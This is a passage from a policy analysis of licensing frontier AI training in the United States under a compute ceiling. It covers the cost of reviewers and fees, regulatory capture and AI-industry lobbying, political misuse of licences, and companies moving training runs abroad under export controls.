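Lowering the ceiling over time would bring back some of the work. If the agency lowered the trigger threshold at the same pace, many more developers would need licences. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that by 2030 a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 will cost less than $100,000 to train. Hundreds of companies and universities could afford that. At 300 applications a year, compute checks would need 50 people, while full reviews would need 1,200, nearly as many as the FAA's certification service employs.

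### Paying for more reviewers

Developers could pay for the reviews. Drug and device companies do this at the FDA. *Certified Safe* reports that fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion budgeted for medical product safety in 2024. Federal law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover even more, nearly all of its budget, from the companies it regulates. In recent years the commission has charged a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on an application. At that rate, eight reviewers working 150 hours a month for six months would cost about $2.2 million, close to the estimate based on IFP's figures.

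A $2 million application fee would be about 0.4 per cent of the cost for a company spending $500 million on the computing for a training run. Smaller developers would find it much harder to pay, so the fee could rise with the size of the run. An agency with a strict ceiling would collect less from application fees, because companies would not pay to apply for runs that the law forbade, yet the agency would still have to look for those runs. An annual charge on large data centres would provide steadier income that did not depend on how many licences the agency granted.

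With fees, the agency could also pay much higher salaries. If each reviewer cost $1 million a year, almost three times IFP's estimate, the 120 reviewers would cost $120 million. That is $4 million for each of the 30 runs, still less than 1 per cent of the cost of the computing. The obstacle is federal pay law. NIST already has some special authority to hire technical experts, and a Senate bill, S. 3952, would extend it through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A licensing statute would probably need to go further and exempt reviewers from the ordinary limits on pay.

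None of this would help in the first year. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief from Guha and colleagues' project, says setting up a licensing agency and its standards would take months, if not years. Congress would have to pay the first salaries before any fees arrived, and should probably do so well before the licensing requirement took effect.

### Borrowing expertise

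Kratsios would like talented people to join the government for "tours of duty" and then return to their careers. This may attract researchers who want to serve but would not accept a permanent pay cut. NIST's notice already offers appointments of up to four years. However, short appointments would mean frequent turnover. If 120 reviewers each stayed two years, the agency would have to replace 60 a year, and if each new reviewer took three months to become useful, it would lose an eighth of its capacity to training. Some reviewers would also be reviewing companies they hoped to work for next.

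The agency could also borrow staff from universities and other departments. The Department of Energy, for instance, has nuclear experts whom an AI agency would struggle to recruit. But IFP considers staff loans a piecemeal solution that could not sustain even a minimal version of CAISSI.

The FRONTIER Act would have the government license private assessors, who can pay market salaries, to examine the largest developers. This would move much of the work outside the government, but it would not greatly increase the number of people able to do it. Assessors, developers and the agency would all recruit from the same small group, and the agency would still need enough experts to recognise a poor assessment. AI companies can currently limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them, the Associated Press notes. A statute would have to guarantee the assessors' access, and it would be safer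 if the agency chose the assessor for each training run.

AI tools could save the most labour in reading test records. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. Checking takes more work when the model acts as an agent. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that examiners have to look at every step an agent takes, because a correct result can hide a serious mistake along the way.

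A language model could read all these records quickly and pick out suspicious passages for a human reviewer. If this halved the time for each review, the agency would need 60 reviewers instead of 120. But the most capable tools would come from the companies under review, and a tool might miss the same faults as the model it was checking. The agency could measure this by planting known faults in test records and counting how many the tool missed. It would also have to keep enough experienced reviewers to check a random sample by hand, since planted faults can only be of kinds already known.

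## Capture of the agency by the companies it licenses

An agency that relies on AI companies for staff, information and testing tools may come to serve their interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. Many critics expect an AI licence to protect the leading developers from newcomers, and a conditional licence could well do that. A ceiling on capability would stop the leaders first, so they have less reason to ask for one, but once it existed they would have a strong reason to get it raised.

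### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors can be worth a great deal to a few companies while costing each customer very little, so only the companies organise. Stigler thought control over who may enter a market was one of the main things an industry would seek from the state, and a licensing requirement is a form of that control.

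Interest groups can evidently influence a numerical limit as well as a vague standard. One of Stigler's tests examined the maximum weights that American states set in the early 1930s for trucks, which competed with railways for freight. He found that the limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

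Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Carson Ezell, edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) with the historian David Moss. They argue that scholars diagnose capture too readily. In their view, a scholar who claims capture must say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry intended the change and worked for it. Carpenter and Moss also point out that companies may use their influence to weaken regulation, whereas Stigler was mostly concerned with rules that shut out competitors.

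Groups other than the licensed companies can capture a regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens. Some people in these fields might support a low cap on AI capability to protect their jobs, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk.

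### How companies could gain influence

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies concerned.

Suppose Congress sets a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP and tells the agency to lower it as algorithms improve. Developers know most about the rate of improvement because they can see their own unpublished results. If the compute needed for a given capability is falling tenfold a year but developers persuade the agency that it is falling threefold, the ceiling after two years will be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP when it should be 10^25. Companies could produce this error without lying, by submitting only the studies that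 found slow progress.

A company can also supply too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) uses the term "information capture" for cases where companies gain control of a decision by burying it in technical material that few others have the resources to read. The agency will also depend on the developer during testing, because its staff will need help from the developer's engineers to get good results from an unfamiliar model. A statute can make a company hand over the model much more easily than it can make the engineers helpful.

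The agency would probably recruit many reviewers from AI developers, and higher pay would later draw some of them back. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might hire them. Licence reviewers would also apply technical judgement to a company's application, though a reviewer who only checked a compute total would have less room for leniency.

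Companies can lobby the agency directly when it writes its rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. If the agency could adjust the capability ceiling by rulemaking, developers would presumably submit the longest and most technical comments.

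Large companies also gain when compliance is expensive. An application that cost $10 million to prepare and review would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $500 million training run and 50 per cent to that of a $20 million run. At present, a trigger threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt the smaller run, because $20 million buys far less compute. The barrier to smaller companies would grow if the agency lowered the threshold as algorithms improved.

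### The critics' case against licensing

Opposition on these grounds began the week Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in May 2023. Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group that favours limited government, called his proposal a "regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*. It argued that Altman could easily recommend a licence because OpenAI already had billions of dollars behind it, and that a startup with a better product might stay small to avoid the costs of compliance. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) added that established companies could influence the design of the requirements and so raise their competitors' costs.

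In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that protecting incumbents would make AI less safe as well as less competitive. If thousands of applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone rejected once may be rejected everywhere. Licensed companies would also gain more power over policy, because they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a varied group of academics, companies and charities to develop and test the most advanced models.

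Civil liberties groups share the concern about market power. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed policies that "entrench the biggest companies and gatekeepers with AI licensing schemes". The phrase could cover copyright licences for training data as well as permission to train. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Swanson considers the greatest threat to be a partnership between the government and large AI companies in the name of safety. He would rely on competition between open and closed models.

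Developers of open models have a particular reason to worry. The licence that Anderljung and colleagues describe would require protection against theft, but a developer that intends to publish its weights has no reason to guard them. An agency that applied this condition literally would exclude open frontier models, however carefully tested, and customers would have to rent access from the remaining companies.

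Narayanan and Kapoor also say that licensing is infeasible to enforce, because training costs keep falling. This is in tension with their warning about concentration, since a licence that everyone can ignore protects nobody from competition. Both claims could still be partly true, because a startup with investors and a public address would obey the law even if a determined offender would not. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a licence would provide a few years' delay at most, which many supporters of a cap would welcome.

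The incumbents' own behaviour is some evidence against the critics. If a licence were such a valuable barrier, OpenAI would probably have kept asking for one. Instead, Altman changed his position. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes him urging lawmakers in June 2026 to pay for more testing without requiring companies to get approval before release. A defender of Stigler's theory could reply that companies like a protective licence but prefer having no regulator.

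### What the evidence shows so far

The United States has never licensed AI training, so nobody can measure capture of the agency that would do it. Researchers have instead studied the industry's influence on AI policymaking. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how this influence works. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned the capture of academic research, nine the management of information, seven the industry's high status and seven its influence on the media. The experts mainly feared that there would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. These figures reflect the concerns of informed people and don't measure how often the influence succeeds.

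Company spending on influence is much easier to measure. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first three months of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

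The table shows federal lobbying spending by OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known specialist developers. The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The second-quarter figures are the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) minus the first-quarter figures. The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

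| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| April–June | $1.9 million | $1.2 million |
| July–September | $2.1 million | $1.5 million |

These sums are tiny beside the cost of a training run, but the subjects of the lobbying matter. According to Infobae, OpenAI discussed security tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that spending does not prove a company changed any decision, and listing a subject does not reveal which side the company took.

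The industry and its investors have spent far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to sympathetic political groups before the November midterms. Most of this money went to two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal rules. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic and its chief executive, wants stricter ones. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the networks.

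Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won at least 41 of 48 races, and those backed by Public First won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks, because the network supported many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The cryptocurrency industry used the same method. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that the industry's main group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

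The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where they spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, and other candidates may have learned that regulating AI is politically risky. But funding a candidate doesn't guarantee the candidate's loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so politicians may fear voters more than donors.

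By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence shows that companies are trying to influence policy, but not that they have moved it away from the public interest, since Congress often fails to pass bills that no industry opposes. The industry also has no single position that a captured government could serve, since one developer funds a campaign for stricter rules and another's president funds the opposite campaign. Most of the lobbying seems aimed at preventing strong regulation, which is a different danger from the one Stigler's theory would predict, a licence that protects existing companies from competition.

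### What changes under a ceiling

Under a conditional licence, the leading company can keep advancing. It has specialists to write its applications, and if it advises on the requirements, it will recommend the precautions it already takes. Companies behind it have to meet those requirements with money they could have spent on catching up.

A ceiling, by contrast, helps newcomers catch up. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a newcomer's largest run so far is 10^25. If the newcomer increases its compute fivefold a year, the recent rate at the frontier, it will reach the limit in about 17 months. The leader can't train anything larger in the meantime, so it loses one of the main advantages of being rich, though it will still have better algorithms and more customers.

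The leading companies might welcome a ceiling on capability. Each generation of models costs more to train than the last, and no company dares to stop developing more capable ones while its competitors continue. A ceiling would let them all stop at once, which could break competition law if they agreed to it privately. Their training costs would fall, and they might keep their prices high if only three companies had reached the ceiling, but not if twenty were selling similar models.

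A leader that had accepted the ceiling would therefore want to keep others from reaching it, most obviously by making the conditions for runs below the ceiling expensive to meet. This is a weakness of combining a ceiling with a conditional licence, because the conditions that make permitted runs safer can also protect the companies already at the ceiling. Making the conditions stricter as runs approach the ceiling would help, because a newcomer's early models would then face few of them.

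### Raising the limit from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP

Suppose the agency considers raising its ceiling tenfold. The table shows how long three imaginary companies would need to reach each limit if they could all increase their compute fivefold a year. The leader trained its largest model before the law took effect.

| Company | Largest run so far | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
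| Leader | 5 × 10^26 | Already above it | 5 months |
| Follower | 10^26 | Already there | 17 months |
| Newcomer | 10^25 | 17 months | 34 months |

The leader would gain most from the new limit, because neither of the other companies could match its largest run for a year after it reached that limit, and the newcomer would need more than two years. Cost would widen the gap. If a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs $500 million, one of 10^26 costs about $100 million and one of 10^27 about $1 billion. A newcomer that could afford to compete under the old limit might never reach the new one.

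The follower's position is less clear. It could train larger models, but it would lose the protection of a limit that had held the leader back. Chip makers and data-centre owners would benefit no matter which company won, because a training run at the new limit would need ten times as much computation. The public might get more useful models but would bear more of the risk.

If a change that gave the leading company a year alone at the top were worth $5 billion to it, the company could spend $100 million on lobbying and break even by raising the chance of that change by two percentage points. Washington lobbyists earned less than $134 million from all AI work in 2025, so $100 million would be more than three-quarters of that total. Current lobbying budgets are therefore a poor guide to what companies would spend once a single cap limited their growth.

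A tenfold increase in a published ceiling would be easy to notice, so a company might do better to persuade the agency to change which compute counts towards the ceiling. If reinforcement learning made up half of a developer's training compute and the agency stopped counting it, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would in practice allow 2 × 10^26, and few newspapers would report the change. A law meant to resist capture would have to protect the counting rules as firmly as the ceiling.

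### Which safeguards would help

Blumenthal and Hawley propose strict conflict-of-interest rules in their framework. Such rules usually forbid officials to own shares in companies they regulate, or to decide cases involving a recent employer. They would prevent the simplest form of capture, in which a reviewer profits when an application succeeds. They would also be awkward to apply, because employees of private companies can't always sell their shares quickly, and if a handful of developers submit most of the applications, a reviewer who can't handle those from one developer is much less useful.

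These rules do nothing about a reviewer who hopes for a job at a licensed company later. A waiting period addresses this by barring officials from joining one for, say, a year after they leave. It could also discourage good candidates, who may value experience at the agency mainly because it leads to a better-paid job. The agency could pay people while they wait. If 60 of its 120 reviewers left each year and each received $350,000, this would cost $21 million a year, half as much as the agency spends on employing its reviewers. An agency with five engineers checking compute totals could do the same for well under $1 million.

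Publishing decisions would help outsiders detect favouritism. Wei and colleagues recommend more transparency, independent funding for research and better access to policymakers for civil society. A full safety review contains trade secrets and information useful to attackers, so the agency would have to withhold much of it. But it could publish the compute total for every run, the counting method and any exemption. A rival or a university could then check whether the agency had treated similar applications alike.

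Congress could also fix the ceiling in the statute. Companies would then have to persuade legislators in public instead of officials in technical meetings. They already know how to do that, as the election spending shows, but changing the law would be difficult. NDTV Profit points out that it is much easier to stop or weaken a federal law than to pass one, since a law needs both chambers and the president's signature. Leading the Future's spokesman similarly said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

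That obstacle would make the ceiling hard to lower as well as to raise. If algorithms kept improving while the ceiling stayed fixed, companies could defeat the cap by blocking every amendment. If the statute instead lowered the ceiling automatically each year, companies that wanted to keep the old one would need a majority for a new law, and supporters of the cap would only have to block it. The ceiling might fall too fast, but automatic reductions are probably the strongest protection against capture that a statute could offer.

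Outside assessors could check the agency's work as well as the developers'. If developers hire the assessors, as under the FRONTIER Act, the assessors have a reason to be lenient because they depend on the developers' fees. The agency could instead collect the fees and assign assessors at random. University assessors would not necessarily be independent either, since most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named academic capture as a channel of influence.

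### When the government misuses the licence

The government could also use licences to reward allies or punish critics. Americans for Prosperity raised this danger in 2023, asking whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get a licence for its chatbot. People with other politics could ask the same about a company that had offended the current president. The agency's head would probably not resist much, because the president could dismiss them at will.

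The government and the leading developers already have close dealings. Campaign Legal Center says AI companies were among the donors who gave millions of dollars towards Trump's 2025 inauguration, and calls his approach to government explicitly transactional. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections. Kommersant's *FT*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, says that the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 after restricting Anthropic's models, and that officials had discussed taking government stakes in leading AI companies. None of this proves that an official favoured or punished anyone. But a government that owned shares in one applicant would profit from refusing another, and the refused company would find it hard to believe that safety was the reason.

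A company that suspected retaliation could go to court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its views on guns. But a retaliatory motive is hard to prove when the agency can point to a real weakness in the application, and almost every application for a frontier training run will have one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* predicts that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection will be only a minimal obstacle to licensing, so a company treated worse than its rival might not succeed with that argument alone.

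A flat ceiling leaves officials less room for this kind of abuse, but they could still harass a company that criticized them, even if its training runs were below the ceiling. They could demand more documents, inspect the company repeatedly or leave its applications unanswered. Congress could limit this by requiring the agency to approve any run below the ceiling that meets published conditions, and by treating only those runs as approved if the agency doesn't answer within a fixed period.

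## Moving training abroad to escape a refusal

A company that has been refused a licence in the United States may still be able to rent American chips in another country and train its model there. At the end of 2026, US export law would do little to prevent this, because its AI chip rules are meant to restrict China and certain other countries' access to computing power, not American companies' access. Congress could mostly prevent it with a licensing law that applies to American companies wherever they train. Such a law could not bind Chinese developers in the same way, and they are the harder problem for a cap on capability.

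### What would have to move

Moving a training project abroad can mean moving its legal seat, staff, files or computation. Lawyers can set up a foreign subsidiary in days or weeks. Moving the parent company takes longer because shareholders have to approve the move, and they may owe tax on it. Even then, Congress can treat the company as American. Since 2004, US tax law has done so when a company reincorporates abroad and its former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new one. A licensing statute could use the same test.

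A company that moves a training run abroad may not need to move its engineers, since they can run a distant cluster from an office in California. It would have to move them only if the law forbade them to work on the training run from the United States. Relocating a few hundred engineers could then take many months, because they have homes, families and visas.

The files are the fastest part of a training run to move abroad. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes to send. The text for a run on 26 trillion tokens might fill 100 terabytes, which would take about a day.

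Computation is the hardest part of training to move abroad. A large data centre takes a year or more to build and needs a lot of power and scarce chips. Renting is quicker, but few owners have 100,000 idle chips. An agency trying to stop a training run abroad would therefore do best to focus on the chips.

### How much computing power lies abroad

Most known AI computing power is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the combined performance of 500 systems in March 2025, and China had 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the paper estimates that its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

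The remaining tenth could still be a problem, because a country needs only one sufficiently large site to exceed a ceiling on the size of a run. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 and several American partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre on a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026, enough to power about 140,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

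Other sites are also large. The developers of Stargate Norway planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. The full Abu Dhabi campus would be much larger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030 and would need about five gigawatts of power.

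A site's owner may matter as much as its location. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that American technology companies owned most of the world's data centres above 10 megawatts, which gives the US some legal power over sites abroad. They also warned that strict American rules could lead these companies to transfer overseas data centres to foreign owners. In the short term, they expected data-protection laws and faster service from nearby data centres to discourage customers from moving. Those considerations matter less for training a model than for serving it to the public, because training doesn't involve answering customers' requests.

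### A refused company in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American company applies to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the agency refuses, because the ceiling is 10^26. The company sets up a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi and rents 140,000 American chips there. The run would take about two months.

Suppose also that the licensing statute forbids unlicensed training only within the United States. The table lists where US law could still affect the plan and what Congress could add at each point.

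| Point of contact | US law at the end of 2026 | What a licensing law could add |
|---|---|---|
| The parent company | No rule against the run | A ban on unlicensed runs anywhere by the company or a business it controls |
| American staff | Free to take part | Penalties for knowingly helping |
| Weights and code sent abroad | No specific control on model weights | An export licence for any large run |
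| New chips for the site | Usually an export licence, with approval presumed | A condition that the buyer refuse unlicensed runs |
| Chips already installed | Limits on large-scale use by companies from China and other listed countries | The same limits for any unlicensed run |
| An American company operating the site | No duty to ask for a training licence | A duty to see one before supplying compute |
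| Investors and lenders | Limits on investing in Chinese AI | A ban on financing unlicensed runs |
| The finished model | No binding approval before sale | A ban on its sale or use in the United States |

On these assumptions, the company could probably go ahead with training abroad. The government might try to improvise, as it did when it used an export letter to restrict Claude Fable 5, but a court could reasonably ask why Congress had limited the ban to American territory.

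### Control over chips and weights

The US government came closest to controlling where companies train frontier models with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced in its last week. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), close allies could buy advanced chips freely. For most other countries, the bureau would presume approval until the country had received a set allocation, and then refuse. For arms-embargoed countries, including China, it would presume denial.

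An American company could also obtain a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, provided it kept at least half its controlled chips in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. These shares would have kept most computing power at home, but they would not have enforced a ceiling. A company with a million chips could have put 70,000 of them in the United Arab Emirates. Running at 10^15 operations per second each and 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could have completed the forbidden run in about four months.

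The rule would also have imposed the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025). Exporters would have needed permission to send many countries the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The control would have covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, so it could have applied to a model that had never been in the United States.

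But the rule would not have stopped the company in Abu Dhabi. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could move their weights without permission to any country not under an arms embargo. The rule also exempted models with openly available weights, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. It was meant to keep advanced models from adversaries, so it made sense to trust American companies. A licensing agency enforcing a ceiling would need the same reach over weights made abroad, without the exemption for American companies.

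The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Officials argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage diplomatic relations. A replacement took eighteen months. One draft went to other departments for comment in February 2026 and disappeared from the government's tracking system in March, as Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports.

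The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips replaced the Diffusion Rule and formally repealed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed the control on model weights and the provision for weights made abroad.

Chips for Abu Dhabi still need American permission in most cases. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the bureau presumes approval for the United Arab Emirates and requires no licence if the recipient and all the users are on an approved list. Buying from a foreign manufacturer would not necessarily avoid these controls, because the United States also claims authority over certain chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule keeps this authority worldwide.

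The most useful precedent for a ceiling is how the November rule treats chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need new permission if it starts using these chips to supply large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. According to WilmerHale, whoever holds the chips is responsible for complying, even an operator that had no part in importing them, and data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Congress could apply the same mechanism to unlicensed training. The rule's threshold of about 750 H100s would be low enough for this, because that many chips at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 10^25 operations in a year, a tenth of the ceiling in the example.

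Current US policy also makes conditions on chip exports less likely. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a Commerce Department programme that invites American companies to export complete packages of AI technology. A government that wants foreign customers to choose American chips will be reluctant to attach conditions that make the chips less attractive.

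### Law that follows the company

Congress could instead forbid American companies to train above the ceiling anywhere in the world. It would have to say so explicitly, because courts presume that US statutes apply only within the United States. The Supreme Court relied on that presumption in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), when it refused to apply an American securities law to shares bought on a foreign exchange.

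Other American laws already apply to Americans abroad. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 bans American companies and citizens from bribing foreign officials, even if the bribery takes place entirely overseas. A closer parallel to a training licence is the rule that American nuclear engineers need government permission before they help many foreign reactor programmes. The embargo on Cuba extends to foreign subsidiaries that Americans own or control. A licensing law would need a similar provision, since otherwise an American developer's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi could claim exemption as a foreign company.

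Rules for individual Americans can take effect quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the help that American citizens and residents could give to advanced chip production in China. Within days, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. An AI developer that lost all its American engineers would struggle to finish a frontier training run, though one with mostly foreign staff might manage.

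Getting evidence is the harder problem, because US inspectors cannot enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi without local permission and the company could describe its work there as running models for customers. The agency would have to rely on financial records, chip suppliers and employees who came forward. The agency would still have considerable power over a company whose executives, bank accounts and customers were mostly in the United States. A developer that moved all of these abroad would have much less to lose, but it would also have given up much of what made it a leading company.

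### Access to the American market

The United States could also bar anyone from selling or using a model trained above the ceiling, wherever the training took place. The European Union's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models placed on the European market, including those trained elsewhere, although it doesn't limit their size.

Companies will make changes to stay in a valuable market. Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. Those changes cost little, but a company that had spent $500 million on a forbidden model would have much more to give up.

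Suppose the model could earn $5 billion worldwide, 40 per cent of it in the United States. Exclusion from the American market would cost the company $2 billion, but the remaining $3 billion would still be six times the cost of the training run. To deter the company, the law would also have to put its other American business at risk, for instance by barring all its products until it deleted the model.

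A country can enforce its laws against a company that operates from abroad if the company serves customers in that country. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance moved between countries and for years claimed to have no headquarters. But it had served American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Its founder also pleaded guilty and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, so even when a country has strong legal power over a company, enforcement can depend partly on who is president.

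A market ban is weaker against a company that doesn't need to sell the model. The company could use the model privately to design better algorithms, or use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the ceiling. The agency would have to require proof of how each large model on the market was trained, including any larger model that supplied its training data. It would have to ask foreign developers for the same proof, or American companies would face stricter rules at home than their competitors. If a developer published the weights of a forbidden model, people could still download it even if a market ban stopped respectable companies from using it.

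### Whether companies really leave

Economists have studied the similar question of whether strict environmental rules drive factories abroad. A 1995 review by Adam Jaffe and colleagues found little evidence that American environmental regulation had greatly harmed manufacturers' competitiveness. Rema Hanna (2010) found a clearer effect on multinational companies. Those subject to tougher rules under the Clean Air Act increased their foreign assets by about 5 per cent and their foreign output by about 9 per cent. Companies evidently moved some work abroad, but on a limited scale.

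A ceiling might drive more training abroad than these figures suggest, because it forbids a product, whereas most pollution rules only make one more expensive. Developers also don't need to train near their customers, since they can deliver the results over the internet. But moving could be harder for them than for most factories, because a frontier run depends on far more specialised equipment and the US government controls much of the supply.

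So far, AI companies have threatened to leave a jurisdiction over regulation more often than they have left one. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it later opened several European offices. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation, but this did not involve moving a training run.

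The best-documented cases of companies moving AI work abroad to avoid regulation are those of Chinese companies avoiding American chip controls. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to bring the trained model home. The Financial Times reported later that year that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were also training models in Southeast Asia to use Nvidia chips.

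These companies moved only the computation and the files, leaving their headquarters and most of their staff in China. They did so because a rule denied them something they badly wanted and a nearby country could supply it. A ceiling would put American developers in the same position. The United States took until November 2026 to respond. Besides the controls on remote access, it now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, though it exempts most American-owned recipients.

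Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and many of its staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls, so the move had not freed Manus from Chinese oversight.

The United States does not require a licence to train AI, so no company has left to escape one. American developers have built data centres in the Gulf for cheap energy, investment and new customers, but those sites would also give them somewhere to move training if they were refused a licence at home.

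### Developers the licence never bound

A Chinese company that trains in China with its own money doesn't need the US government's permission. Opponents of a ceiling argue that a ceiling would therefore give China the lead. In a September 2026 speech reported by Roll Call, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. If American capability stopped rising and Chinese developers kept their pace, they would catch up in about seven months. They might take longer, because some of their progress comes from copying American methods and training on American models' answers. The estimate is also based on released models, so it misses whatever either side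 keeps private.

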